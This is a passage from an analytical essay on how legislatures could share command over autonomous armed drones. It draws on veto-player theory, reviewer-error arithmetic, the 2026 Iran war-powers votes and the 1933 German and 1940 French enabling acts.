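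A warrant requirement has a strong domestic precedent, because the 1792 militia law required a judge's notice before the president could act. The record on surveillance is more mixed. In 2001 President Bush secretly let the National Security Agency wiretap some international calls without the warrants that Congress required, and his lawyers defended this partly by citing his power as commander in chief. One judge ruled against the program, an appeals court dismissed the case for lack of standing, and in 2007 the administration put the program under the surveillance court. The president's claim would be stronger for a strike overseas than for calls with one end in the United States. Congress could lower the risk that this claim succeeds by having judges check only whether a mission stays within statutory limits.

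A commission's veto is vulnerable to both the commander-in-chief argument and *Slaughter*. Its backers could try to recast the veto as a finding of fact. Congress would ban the weapon unless the commission certified that the weapon had passed certain tests. The president could fire the commissioners but would still need the certificate. This check would be weaker than a vote on whether the mission is wise, but easier to defend.

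Giving individual legislators a say over orders is the least promising design. In 1984 Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists proposed that a committee of congressional leaders approve any first use of nuclear weapons. Unlike the full Congress, a small committee could meet quickly and keep a secret. But the Constitution bars members of Congress from holding federal office. In 1991 the Supreme Court also struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions by the authority running Washington's airports. The Court is very unlikely to allow legislators a veto over the commander-in-chief after denying them one over an airport authority.

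The same problem would arise if a legislator held the code that unlocks a fleet of drones. Congress could instead give the code to a Pentagon official and make releasing it a crime until a joint resolution becomes law. The president could fire that official, but the replacement would face the same penalty.

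## Veto players, deadlock and the choice of default

Even if courts uphold a rule for splitting command, it can fail because the people who share command disagree. The political scientist George Tsebelis set out the best-known theory of such deadlocks in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). A veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change existing policy, which he calls the status quo. For an ordinary American law, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president. A proposal can pass only if every veto player prefers it to the status quo, and Tsebelis calls the set of such proposals the "winset". When the winset is small, policy is hard to change.

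### Three players on a line

Suppose the House wants to allow 50 armed drones to patrol a strait, the Senate 100 and the president 300, and each prefers whichever number is closer to its own. If no drones are flying, the House will accept anything up to 100, because 100 is as far from 50 as zero is. The Senate will accept up to 200.

| Status quo | House accepts | Senate accepts | President accepts | All three accept |
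|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 drones | 0 to 100 | 0 to 200 | Any number up to 300 | 0 to 100 |
| 300 drones | Any number up to 300 | Any number up to 300 | Only 300 | Only 300 |

If no drones are flying, the president can get about 100 at most. If 300 are already on patrol, he keeps them all, although both chambers would rather have 100. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, and only the status quo differs. Tsebelis calls it a tautology that people who like the status quo like stability, and he is surprised how often others ignore it. Anyone who wants to restrain autonomous force should therefore want many veto players before a launch and few afterwards.

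The distance between veto players' preferences matters as well as the number of players. If the House wanted only 10 drones, it would accept at most 20, so the president could get no more. A new veto player makes a difference only if its preference is more extreme than the others'. A commission that wanted 20 drones would lower the limit from 100 to 40, but one that wanted 80 would change nothing, because the House would already have rejected anything the commission disliked. Tsebelis calls a veto player that makes no difference "absorbed".

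The outcome also depends on who writes the proposal. A president who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will ask for 99 drones, but if the House wrote the proposal, it would offer him 50. Both Gillibrand's bill and the German law have the executive write the request and forbid legislators to amend it, so they give the executive close to the most the legislature will accept.

Tsebelis cites the European Community as evidence for the theory. In practice its governments had needed unanimity to pass laws, so each one was a veto player. After they moved to qualified majority voting in 1987, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years. But the governments changed the rule because they wanted a single market, so the new rule can't be the only cause.

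### The votes that sustain a veto

The president is a weaker veto player than the line suggests, because Congress can override him. Keith Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the decisive vote in American lawmaking is the one that overrides a veto or ends a filibuster, not the one that completes a simple majority. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2020) set out his model in four steps. First, the legislator in the middle proposes a bill or leaves policy alone. Three-fifths of the Senate must then agree to end a filibuster. The president signs or vetoes the bill. Finally, two-thirds of each house can override a veto.

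Two-thirds means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, so either 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough to sustain a veto.

Suppose we rank the representatives, and separately the senators, by how many drones they want, from fewest to most. An override succeeds only if the 290th representative and the 67th senator support it. If both want 200 drones, Congress can cut a patrol of 300 to any number above 100. If either wants 290, Congress can cut it only to a number above 280.

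On the votes cast, the June 2026 resolution on Iran was 67 representatives and 16 senators short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Zengerle reported that only four Republicans in each chamber supported it. A veto would therefore have defeated a joint resolution with the same support.

The number of votes needed to stop the drones depends mostly on the default, assuming that everyone votes and that the president and vice president want the drones to fly.

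| Rule | Votes needed to stop the drones |
|---|---|
| Congress must approve, and senators can filibuster | 41 senators or 218 representatives |
| Congress must approve, with no filibuster | 51 senators or 218 representatives |
| Congress can halt them by concurrent resolution, if that binds the president | 51 senators and 218 representatives |
| Congress can halt them by joint resolution, over a veto | 67 senators and 290 representatives |

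Krehbiel expects gridlock even when one party controls Congress and the White House. David Mayhew counted major American laws and found no significant difference between periods of unified and divided government. Tsebelis attributes Mayhew's finding to the filibuster, which usually forces the majority to win some votes from the other party. An expedited procedure that forbids filibusters would take that leverage away from the minority.

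Absent members can also raise the threshold. When a rule requires a majority of all members, every absence counts as a vote against. If a third of the members are away, three-quarters of those present must agree. South Korea's Assembly needed 151 votes to end martial law, which was nearly 80 percent of the members who had reached the chamber. A party that votes against every military mission has a similar effect, because supporters must find their majority among everyone else.

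Deadlock also gives more power to whoever interprets the existing rules. Tsebelis notes that judges or officials may set policy when politicians cannot act. If Pentagon lawyers classed a new drone as semi-autonomous, so that it needed no vote, Congress could overrule them only by passing another law, which the president could veto.

### What several approvers let through

Veto player theory assumes that people want different things, but even people with the same goal make mistakes. In *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), the economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Stiglitz modeled how an organization's structure affects how those mistakes combine. Each reviewer in their model sees a proposal and can only approve or reject it.

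Suppose each reviewer approves 90 percent of good uses of force and 30 percent of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. Three reviewers who must all agree will approve 2.7 percent of the bad uses (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) but only 72.9 percent of the good ones (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

If two of the three approvals are enough, a bad use can pass with either two or three. There are three ways to pick the reviewer who refuses, so the chance of exactly two approvals is 3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 18.9 percent. Adding the 2.7 percent chance that all three approve gives 21.6 percent. The same method works for any number of reviewers and any threshold.

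| Approvals required | Bad uses approved | Good uses approved |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 30% | 90% |
| Both of two | 9% | 81% |
| Any one of three | 65.7% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 21.6% | 97.2% |
| All three | 2.7% | 72.9% |
| Three of five | 16.3% | 99.1% |
| Four of five | 3.1% | 91.9% |
| All five | 0.2% | 59.0% |

Requiring approval from two of three reviewers blocks more bad uses and approves more good ones than relying on one reviewer. Requiring four of five blocks almost as many bad uses as unanimity among three and approves far more good ones, but it requires finding five people who can judge independently.

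The table also shows that if a commission always needs three votes, vacancies make it approve fewer uses, both good and bad. With five members it approves 99.1 percent of good uses and 16.3 percent of bad ones. With two seats empty, the remaining three must be unanimous, and the figures fall to 72.9 and 2.7 percent.

Whether to require unanimity depends on how common and how harmful bad requests are. Suppose the executive sends 100 requests, of which 90 are good. Compared with a two-of-three rule, unanimity blocks about 22 more good requests and two more bad ones. Unanimity is therefore better only if a bad use does at least roughly 12 times as much harm as a good use does good. Using a robot force to help a president stay in power illegally would easily do that much harm. A mistaken patrol abroad might not, unless it started a war.

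Delay is also a problem. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) point out in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that reviewers who work at the same time finish sooner than reviewers who work in sequence. A sequence saves some effort because later reviewers never see what earlier ones rejected. For the 100 requests above, three reviewers in sequence would read about 258 files in total instead of 300, which is a small saving if each stage takes a week. The House and the Senate, which voted 65 days apart on the September resolution about Iran, could vote on identical texts in the same week.

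The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that approvers vote independently. If they vote alike, they count as one approver and the figure goes back to 30 percent. Three reviewers who read the same misleading Pentagon file are likely to make the same mistake, even if they belong to rival parties. The model also covers honest errors better than bad faith, since a president planning a coup would write his request to look like a good one.

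### Does sharing command lose wars?

The main military objection is that a country that must vote before it fights will respond too slowly, and that enemies who know this will attack it. Poland is the best evidence for this. In the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. During the 30-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one session passed any laws. The country could not raise taxes for a large army, and its neighbors paid deputies to use the veto. Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty in 1764 to keep the veto. Poland abolished it in 1791, Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Poland's neighbors had divided the whole country among themselves.

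In Poland, however, every deputy was a veto player. A majority vote in one or two chambers is much easier to win, though it can still be close. In August 1941, four months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the US House of Representatives voted 203 to 202 to extend conscripts' service. One more vote against the extension could have sent much of the army home.

Legislatures can also act quickly once an attack has happened. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, with one dissenting vote. It authorized force against those responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001 within three days. Both votes followed clear attacks on American territory, however, and a confusing clash between drones in a distant strait would probably divide members more.

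Political scientists have also asked whether democracies, which share power more than dictatorships do, win more of their wars. In *A Closer Look at Case Studies on Democracy, Selection Effects, and Victory*, Dan Reiter defends the view he developed with Allan Stam that they do. In their count of wars since 1816, democracies won 93 percent of those they started, and dictatorships about 60 percent. They argue that this is partly because elected leaders need public consent and so avoid wars they expect to lose.

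The political scientist Michael Desch doubts that democracy makes much difference to who wins wars, and Downes (2009), in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies*, challenged Reiter and Stam's statistical evidence that it does. Their data left out wars that ended in a draw. Once Downes included draws and separated the countries that had joined a war late, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win. Vietnam was one of the omitted draws. American officials knew in advance that escalation would probably bring a costly stalemate, but President Johnson escalated, partly because he feared that pulling out would destroy his domestic program. Congress had voted almost unanimously in 1964 to let him use force, so a second institution's consent did not prevent that war.

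Neither side found that democracies lose more often, which is some comfort to supporters of shared command. But these studies compare whole political systems, and most of the democracies in them let the executive start a war alone. Comparing countries with and without a parliamentary veto would be closer to the question, but countries with a veto may be safe because of where they are. *External Threat and Democratic Institutions*, by Peters and Wagner, found that countries facing more outside threat are less likely to have a veto. The finding also shows that governments under real threat think a veto is dangerous, or at least say so.

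This objection applies less to a rule that covers only autonomous weapons than to a general consent rule, because the president could still answer an attack with crewed ships and aircraft. That fallback fails if an enemy's drones are too fast or too numerous for crews to handle, which may be when a country wants drones of its own.

### Ways to avoid or break a deadlock

The most common remedy is an emergency window, in which the executive may use force at once but must stop after a fixed time unless the legislature has approved. Germany's exception for imminent danger and the American 60-day clock are examples. In the drone example, the president could launch 300 drones immediately, but the default would return to zero when the window closed, so he would still have to bargain.

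A window does the least harm if it is short, since American forces fired on 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. A law could also limit the amount of force, for example by closing the window after 72 hours or after 50 drones have fired, whichever comes first. An enemy who knew the limits could wait 72 hours or use decoys to draw fire from all 50 drones. Congress would also have to bar a second window in the same conflict for some months, so that a president could not open one after another. The drones would then be grounded if the enemy attacked again during those months.

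Fighting may also change what legislators will accept. If American sailors came under fire and both chambers' preferred number rose to 150 drones, each would accept up to 300. The president would get his whole patrol, partly because he had already started it.

A legislature can avoid a rushed vote by approving some defensive uses in advance, such as shooting down missiles aimed at a base. This is the only remedy fast enough for an attack that lasts seconds. But one vote covers thousands of decisions, so a mistake in it lasts until the approval expires. The executive also has a reason to call other missions defensive. Limiting the approval to named places and to objects rather than people would help, though it would then not cover firing at attackers on foot.

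Expedited votes keep a legislature from refusing by simply not voting, and they let opponents of a war try again. The Senate voted against the Iran war in June on its tenth attempt, according to ABC13 Houston's *Senate for first time approves a war powers resolution* (2026). But members have less time to study a weapon, and a majority may not last. The Senate reversed itself a day later. Each failed attempt also gives government lawyers a vote to cite as consent.

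Ties need a rule as well. The vice president votes when the Senate is evenly divided, so under Gillibrand's bill 50 senators and the vice president could approve the president's weapons. In September 2026 the Senate rejected an Iran resolution by one vote with a Democrat absent. DeCamp (2026), in *Senate Narrowly Defeats Iran War Powers Resolution*, observed that if the absent senator had voted for it, Vice President JD Vance could have broken the tie to defeat it. He would not have needed to, because a tied measure fails. The tie-breaking vote therefore matters most when a president is asking for permission. The Senate could require 51 senators to bring an approval to the floor, much as it requires 60 to end a filibuster, but an evenly divided Senate could then withhold a weapon that troops need.

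The last remedy is to let one body halt an operation alone, so that only one veto player has to agree. Under *Chadha*, Congress cannot give either house that power directly, but a sunset clause, which ends an authorization on a set date unless Congress renews it, has nearly the same effect. If an authorization to fly the drones lasts 30 days, either chamber can end the patrol by declining to renew it.

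This would be a strong check, but allies could not count on a mission that either chamber might end within a month, and an enemy might keep fighting in the hope that a renewal vote would fail. Repeated votes would also end some good missions. If each chamber approved a good mission 90 percent of the time and all votes were independent, both chambers would approve it 81 percent of the time. Only 53 percent of good missions would then survive three monthly renewals, and 28 percent would survive six. Members usually repeat their earlier votes, so the real losses would be smaller. Still, a renewal every 90 days would probably be a better compromise for patrols abroad. For armed machines on American streets, the limits of one to two weeks in Blumenthal's bill would be easier to justify.

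## When one party controls every branch

Requiring more approvals screens out bad orders only if approvers judge for themselves, and politicians from the same party often don't. Russia is an extreme example. Its constitution requires the Federation Council, the upper house of parliament, to consent before the president uses troops abroad, a prior-authorization rule like Germany's. On 22 February 2022, two days before the invasion of Ukraine, the council consented by 153 votes to none because nobody in the chamber was willing to refuse Vladimir Putin.

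Democracies can have a milder version of this problem under unified government, when one party holds both the executive and the legislature. James Madison, defending the US Constitution in 1788, expected the people in each branch to guard its powers against the others, writing that "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that this account became outdated within years, once politicians organized themselves into parties. A senator whose party holds the White House usually gains more from the president's success than from a stronger Senate. According to NYU Law's *A Theory of Government Reenvisioned*, Pildes argued in a 2007 lecture that competition between parties, not branches, drives American government. On this view, Congress checks a president mainly when the other party controls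 it.

Justice Jackson wrote in the steel seizure case that party loyalties are "sometimes more binding than law" and extend a president's control into other branches. The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021) borrows the phrase "situational constitutionalists" for members of Congress whose defense of congressional power depends on who is president.

The law professor Stephen Gardbaum extended the argument to every form of government and added that the voting system matters, according to an abstract on Election Law Blog. Proportional voting, as in Germany, rarely gives one party a majority, so a coalition partner can do some of the checking. In 2010, for example, the Dutch coalition collapsed over Afghanistan. But German coalitions have not refused a deployment request.

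### Party control and the record of American force

In *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force*, William Howell and Jon Pevehouse compared the number of times the United States used force in each quarter from 1945 to 2000 with the partisan makeup of Congress. Presidents used major force more often when their own party was stronger in Congress. Party strength had no detectable effect on minor uses.

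Their later book, *While Dangers Gather*, similarly concluded that presidents are less likely to use force when their opponents control Congress. The effect was strongest for large deployments to places of little strategic importance, where a president has the most room to choose. A patrol of 300 drones would probably count as a minor deployment, so these findings give little reason to expect even a hostile Congress to deter one.

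The behavior of foreign governments could also explain part of the pattern. A president who can't pass laws at home may look for successes abroad, which may make his threats more believable. If other countries then avoid provoking him, there will be fewer occasions for force, and Congress will seem to have restrained him. Howell and Pevehouse studied how presidents responded to crises, but not whether the balance of parties affected how many crises arose.

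Counting seats is also a rough way to measure what Congress wants. The article *Defeat is an orphan* instead used floor speeches from nearly 200 crises since the Second World War. It found that presidents almost always had informal support in Congress, even for smaller operations they ordered alone. Lawfare gives Panama in 1989, the Islamic State in 2014 and Yemen in 2024 as examples. The exceptions were isolated strikes and non-combat deployments that put few American lives at risk.

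This is good evidence that Congress has had more influence than its formal votes suggest. But it is hard to tell from speeches which members judged an operation wise and which went along with their party's president. If presidents defy Congress mainly when few Americans can die, as the exceptions suggest, drones will let them do it on a larger scale.

In *After the Rubicon*, Douglas Kriner found that presidents ended military operations sooner when the opposition party was strong in Congress. Members rarely forced a withdrawal by law, but their hearings, speeches and failed bills made a war politically harder for the president to continue. Democrats controlled the House in early 1984, when President Reagan pulled the Marines out of Lebanon with more than a year of authority left. But a war that is going badly tends both to attract opposition and to end early, so some of the effect credited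 to Congress may be due to setbacks in the war itself.

### The Republicans who voted to end the Iran war

Republicans held the White House, the House and 53 of the 100 Senate seats when the Iran war began. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *How Congress Can Still Influence Trump's Iran War* cites a CNN poll taken shortly afterwards, in which 59 percent disapproved of the war and 41 percent approved. Almost all Republicans still voted with the president in March, so the war's unpopularity alone swayed few of them.

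The Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress Declines to Demand a Say in the Iran War* records some of the lawmakers' reasons. Senator Todd Young had voted in January to require authorization for further action in Venezuela, but thought limiting the president during a fight with Iran would increase the danger. Others argued that Congress did not need to authorize air strikes without ground troops.

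| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Republicans who voted to end the war |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | House | Barrett, Davidson, Fitzpatrick, Massie |
| 23 June | Senate | Cassidy, Collins, Murkowski, Paul |
| 23 July | House | Barrett, Davidson, Fitzpatrick, Massie |
| 23 July | Senate | Collins |
| 15 September | House | Seven members |
| 24 September | Senate | Collins, Murkowski, Paul, Tillis |
| 19 November | Senate | Collins, Murkowski, Paul |

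The missed 60-day deadline seems to have mattered more than the polls. *The Republicans Who Have Voted to Limit Trump's Iran War Powers* (Greene, 2026) traces how Representative Brian Fitzpatrick opposed a resolution in March as dangerously overbroad and supported one in May, citing the deadline. Senator Susan Collins had also voted no in March because she thought the resolution would send Iran the wrong message. On 30 April she wrote of the 60 days, "That deadline is not a suggestion; it is a requirement." No court had enforced the limit, but it gave members of the president's party a reason to oppose him that did not require calling the war a mistake. A rule for autonomous weapons could do the same with a fixed date or a cap on their number.

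Representative Tom Barrett first said Trump had earned the chance to end the conflict quickly. In May he proposed authorizing the war with defined aims and a 90-day limit, and he later voted for the resolutions.

Elections explain some of the votes, though less clearly. Senator Bill Cassidy switched on 19 May, just after losing his primary to an opponent Trump had endorsed (Groves, 2026, *Senate advances bill aimed at ending Iran war*). Thom Tillis, who is retiring, crossed over once, in September, but voted with his party again in November. John Cornyn also lost a primary to a Trump-backed challenger and became more critical of the president, but he did not cross over in these votes. Cassidy had already defied Trump in 2020 by voting to bar hostilities against Iran without authorization from Congress. Collins voted against the war during what Defense One (2026) described as a tough re-election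 campaign.

The June majority also owed a lot to luck. Two Republicans, Mitch McConnell and Dave McCormick, did not vote, according to the Senate Daily Press Gallery's *Tuesday, June 23, 2026* (2026). If both had voted no, the resolution would have failed in a 50–50 tie. One Democrat, John Fetterman, opposed it, as he has consistently.

The president won back two Republicans in a day. Cassidy told reporters that he would support war powers measures until he got a briefing. Vice President Vance and the envoy Steve Witkoff gave him one at the White House that afternoon, and he voted no that night. Rand Paul voted "present" to give Trump room to negotiate, PBS News reported. The president gave up little by briefing Cassidy, especially since the War Powers Resolution already requires presidents to consult Congress.

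Party discipline has tightened since Trump's first term. Republicans held 53 Senate seats then too, but seven Republican senators voted to end American support for the war in Yemen in 2019, and eight voted to restrain him on Iran in 2020. In 2026, no more than four broke with the party on any one vote, although this war was much larger. The number fell from four to three even after the party lost the midterms. Project Euthyna found that in November, 50 of 53 Republicans voted to let the war continue, while 45 of the 46 Democrats and independents who voted were for ending it.

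### What the November midterms change

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). It will be their largest House majority since the 1990 election. Unified government will therefore end in January 2027, while Trump is still president.

The new Democratic majorities will control committees, subpoenas and the House schedule, so Republican leaders will no longer be able to put off a vote on the war, as they did in May. But Democrats still can't make law alone. Anderson (2026) notes in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War* that they will lack the votes to beat a filibuster and will fall far short of overriding a veto. To override, they would need 11 Republican senators, another senator to make up for Fetterman's vote, and about 30 Republican representatives. No more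 than seven House Republicans have voted for any Iran resolution.

The election would make a much bigger difference to a rule of prior authorization, turning it from a formality into a serious obstacle. Suppose a law like Gillibrand's bill were in force and Trump asked Congress to approve 300 armed drones. In the outgoing Congress, he could win approval without any Democratic votes. In the new one, he would need votes from at least 42 Democratic representatives and, with Vance breaking a tie, six Democratic senators.

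### Three approvers who vote alike

In the earlier calculation, one reviewer alone approved 30 percent of bad uses of force, and three independent reviewers who all had to agree approved 2.7 percent. If the three are the president, the House and the Senate, and party loyalty makes them act as a single reviewer half the time, they approve 30 percent of bad uses in that half and 2.7 percent in the other. The average is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 2.7, or about 16 percent.

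| How often the three act as one | Bad uses approved | Good uses approved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.7% | 72.9% |
| A quarter of the time | 9.5% | 77.2% |
| Half the time | 16.4% | 81.5% |
| Three-quarters of the time | 23.2% | 85.7% |
| Always | 30% | 90% |

Two independent reviewers let through 9 percent of bad uses, a smaller share than three reviewers would if they acted as one more than about a quarter of the time. Adding an independent reviewer helps far more than adding another ally of the president. If a fourth body with the same judgment but no loyalty to the president also had to agree, the share of bad uses let through would fall from 16.4 to 4.9 percent, and 73.3 percent of good uses would still pass.

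Opposition parties aren't neutral, though. If the fourth body is the rival party and refuses half of what it would otherwise approve just to hurt the president, bad uses fall to 2.5 percent, but good uses fall to 36.7 percent.

One half is only an illustration. American government has been unified for about 18 of the 58 years since 1969, which would suggest a lower figure. But a president planning to abuse his power can wait until his party holds Congress, when the figure could be close to 30 percent. It could be higher if the abuse appeals to Congress because Congress shares his party, as it might when the target is the other party.

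### Rules that give the other party a say

Several rules could make approval depend on someone outside the president's party. The simplest raise the number of votes required. The table shows how many senators from outside his party a Republican president would need if every senator voted and all Republicans supported him.

| Rule for approval in the Senate | With 53 Republicans (2025–26) | With 44 Republicans (from 2027) |
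|---|---|---|
| 50 votes and the vice president | 0 | 6 |
| 60 votes | 7 | 16 |
| 67 votes | 14 | 23 |
| A majority that includes a fifth of the other side | 10 | 12 |

Congress could get a 60-vote rule just by leaving the expedited vote out of Gillibrand's bill, since the filibuster would then apply. But the majority party could change the rule. Democrats ended the 60-vote hurdle for most nominees in 2013, and Republicans ended it for Supreme Court justices in 2017. Trump has pressed Republicans to abolish the rest of the filibuster, and their Senate leader, John Thune, has said the votes aren't there. A landslide can also give one party enough seats to meet a supermajority rule alone, as in 1937, when Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate.

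A required share of opposition votes would hold up better in a landslide. Northern Ireland's Assembly has a similar rule. Sensitive decisions can pass there with 60 percent of the votes if these include at least 40 percent of unionists and 40 percent of nationalists. But such a rule in effect gives the opposition's leaders a veto. Only one Democratic senator sided with Trump on Iran in November, so he would not have won a fifth of the opposition's votes. Power sharing in Northern Ireland has also been fragile, and disputes between the main parties left it without a working government for about five of the seven years from January 2017.

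A president could get around this rule by cultivating a compliant opposition. Russia, for example, has self-described opposition parties that vote with the Kremlin on war. The American Constitution also gives parties no role, so a statute that weighted votes by party would probably be challenged in court. Congress could avoid that by sending requests to a committee with equal numbers from each party, as the Senate does for ethics complaints, although the full chamber could overrule the committee.

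Staggered long terms are meant to produce approvers appointed by several presidents. But even with ten-year terms on a five-member commission, a party that won two presidential elections in a row would fill four of the seats. Germany protects its Constitutional Court better. Judges serve 12 years and cannot be reappointed, and each needs a two-thirds majority in one chamber of parliament, so the largest parties have to agree on them. This sometimes causes deadlock. In July 2025 the Bundestag called off a vote on three judges because many conservatives would not support one of them, and it filled the seats only in September, after a new candidate replaced her. A 2024 constitutional amendment allows one chamber to fill a seat if the other fails to do so. The same rule would suit a weapons commission, though an American one would still have to deal with the president's power to fire its members.

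States could also choose the approvers, since one party seldom governs every state, but this may not make the approvers independent. The members of Russia's Federation Council represent its regions, and none of them voted no. State legislatures chose US senators until 1913, and their choices followed party lines. They also deadlocked, which left Delaware with no senators at all from 1901 to 1903.

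A more modest version would give a veto to the governor of the state where the armed machines would operate. A governor from the president's party would probably agree to the machines, as Tennessee's did with the National Guard. A hostile governor could refuse even when the machines were needed to protect people from the state itself, as federal troops did at Little Rock. A national panel of governors would avoid depending on a single governor, but the Supreme Court objected in 1997 to a gun law that left state officials to carry out a federal program without presidential control, and it would probably object to such a panel.

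Minority inquiry rights let a minority of legislators investigate the government without blocking its decisions, so they add no deadlock. In Germany, the Bundestag must set up a committee of inquiry if a quarter of its members demand one. The defense committee must also investigate any matter that a quarter of its members raise. In 2013 opposition parties used this power to examine Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone that the defense ministry had abandoned after spending more than €500 million. They could summon witnesses and demand files even though the governing parties had the majority.

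The majority can still soften an inquiry's conclusions, and the quarter of seats needed to force one is hard for a divided opposition to reach. After the 2025 election, the Greens and the Left held 149 of the Bundestag's 630 seats, nine short of the threshold, so they could force an inquiry only with the far-right AfD. The Bundestag had lowered the threshold in 2014, when the governing coalition held four-fifths of the seats, but only for that term.

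Minority parties in Congress have much less power to obtain information. A 1928 law lets seven members of the House oversight committee request it from agencies, but the courts have never settled whether members can enforce the law. A stronger version might let a quarter of either armed services committee obtain the logs of any autonomous weapon within 48 hours. Democrats on those committees could then have demanded the Minab targeting file in March without majority support, though this would not have stopped the strikes on Iran.

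## Legislatures that voted away their own checks

A legislature can repeal any rule that gives the opposition a say. An enabling act goes further by handing the legislature's own lawmaking or checking power to the executive. The German parliament passed the best-known one in March 1933 by more than four votes to one, ending the country's democracy.

### The German vote of 23 March 1933

After the election of 5 March 1933, Adolf Hitler's Nazi party and its nationalist allies held 340 of the 647 seats in the Reichstag, the German parliament. Hitler wanted his cabinet to be able to make laws by itself, including laws that departed from the constitution. This required a constitutional amendment, for which two-thirds of all members (432) had to be present and two-thirds of those present had to vote yes.

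Reichstag members were used to governments that made law without them. Schneider (1953), in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933*, notes that the Reichstag had passed narrower enabling acts in 1914 and 1923. In 1932 it passed five laws, while the president issued 60 emergency decrees.

By the day of the vote, police had arrested many of the 81 Communist members and the rest were in hiding. Their absence made it easier to win two-thirds of those present but harder to reach the quorum of 432. If the 120 Social Democrats and 15 others had stayed at home, the Reichstag could not have voted. Hermann Göring, the Reichstag's president, suggested throwing some Social Democrats out of the hall, which would have made the quorum even harder to reach. The interior minister, Wilhelm Frick, instead proposed a rule that members who were absent without an excuse would count as present, with Göring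 alone deciding who had an excuse.

The Reichstag adopted this rule before it turned to the bill, and only the Social Democrats spoke against it. Schneider thinks the Reichstag gave up parliamentary democracy at that point.

The Catholic Centre Party, with 73 seats, had been negotiating with Hitler. It asked for a small committee that the government would keep informed about its new laws. The foreign minister suggested putting the agreement in writing, but apparently nobody did. Heinrich Brüning, a former chancellor from the Centre, recalled that Hitler and Frick also promised a letter about restoring the civil liberties they had suspended in February, but the letter never came.

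The Reichstag met in an opera house because its building had burned. Nazi paramilitaries surrounded the place, and Hitler offered members a choice "between war or peace," according to Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act*. Otto Wels explained why the Social Democrats would vote no, and then the Centre's chairman, Ludwig Kaas, announced his party's support. By Schneider's estimate, the second and third readings together took about four minutes. The Reichstag passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94, and all the no votes came from Social Democrats. The upper house, which represented the states, agreed unanimously that evening. By then, Hitler's government had taken control of the state governments.

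The party totals show which members could still have stopped the bill.

| What members do | Present | Yes votes needed | Yes votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 538 | 359 | 444 | Passes |
| The Centre votes no | 538 | 359 | 372 | Passes |
| The Centre and its Bavarian sister party vote no | 538 | 359 | 353 | Fails |
| The Centre votes no, with the missing Communists and Social Democrats present | 645 | 430 | 372 | Fails |
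| The Centre and Social Democrats stay away, old quorum rule | 372 | None possible | None | No vote |
| The Centre and Social Democrats stay away, new quorum rule | 372 | 248 | 372 | Passes |

If every member had been free to attend, the Centre could have blocked the act alone. After the arrests it needed 14 more votes, and after the rule change a boycott could no longer block it. A law that requires a legislature's consent therefore also has to protect how the legislature counts its members.

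### What became of the limits in the act

Conservatives hoped the limits in the Enabling Act would restrain Hitler. The act was to expire after four years, or earlier if another government replaced his. The cabinet's laws could not affect the Reichstag and the upper house as institutions, or the rights of the president.

Hitler's main coalition partner left the cabinet in June 1933, but lawyers decided that the government was still the same one. In July the cabinet banned all other parties, leaving only Nazis and their non-party guests in the Reichstag. The government abolished the upper house in February 1934. When President Hindenburg died that August, Hitler took over the presidency. The Reichstag renewed the Enabling Act in 1937 and 1939, and Hitler extended it by decree in 1943.

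The act also weakened the resistance Hitler might have met from officials. Schneider cites Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant of the time, who thought judges and officials would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. Once the Reichstag had voted, they saw no choice but to obey. German judges never challenged the law, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*. A robot army that required a recorded vote before acting would also have obeyed, because the Reichstag had voted.

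### The French vote of 10 July 1940

After Germany defeated France in June 1940, the French government moved to Vichy. On 10 July the two chambers met there as a National Assembly and voted 569 to 80, with 20 abstentions, to give Marshal Philippe Pétain full powers, including the power to write a new constitution. The next day he claimed nearly all the powers of the state by decree. The nation was supposed to ratify the new constitution, but Pétain never put one into force.

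The Académie de Clermont-Ferrand, a French education authority, counts 177 members as absent from the vote. Some had not returned from the army, others were stranded in Morocco, and most Communists had lost their seats after the Soviet Union's pact with Germany. Even if all 177 had attended and voted no, Pétain would still have had two-thirds of the votes.

The defeat did not make the vote inevitable. Lacroix, Méon and Oosterlinck (2019), in *A Positive Effect of Political Dynasties*, argue that France could have appointed a caretaker government, and that members knew they were ending a 70-year-old republic. In the chaos, party leaders had little control over individual votes, which makes the dissenters easier to study. Members whose fathers or other relatives had held office and stood up for democracy were 7.6 to 9.0 percentage points more likely to vote no. That is a large difference, since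 only 12 percent of all participants opposed the law. Lacroix and colleagues favor the explanation that these families passed on democratic values, though they call their evidence for it suggestive.

The French case suggests that weaker party discipline is not enough on its own. Members were unusually free to decide for themselves, but seven in eight of those who voted yes or no still voted yes.

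### Coercion, miscalculation or waiting for others

In *Ruling Oneself Out* (2008), the sociologist Ivan Ermakoff compared the two votes and rejected the usual explanations as incomplete or misleading. He reexamined the German evidence in Politika's *Abdication and political collapse*.

The armed men around the hall do not easily explain why the Centre voted yes, since the Social Democrats were in more danger and all 94 who attended voted no. One could object that the Social Democrats expected persecution whatever they did, while the Centre still had schools and jobs to protect. Ermakoff replies that some Social Democrats thought abstaining might win them some tolerance, so they also had something to lose.

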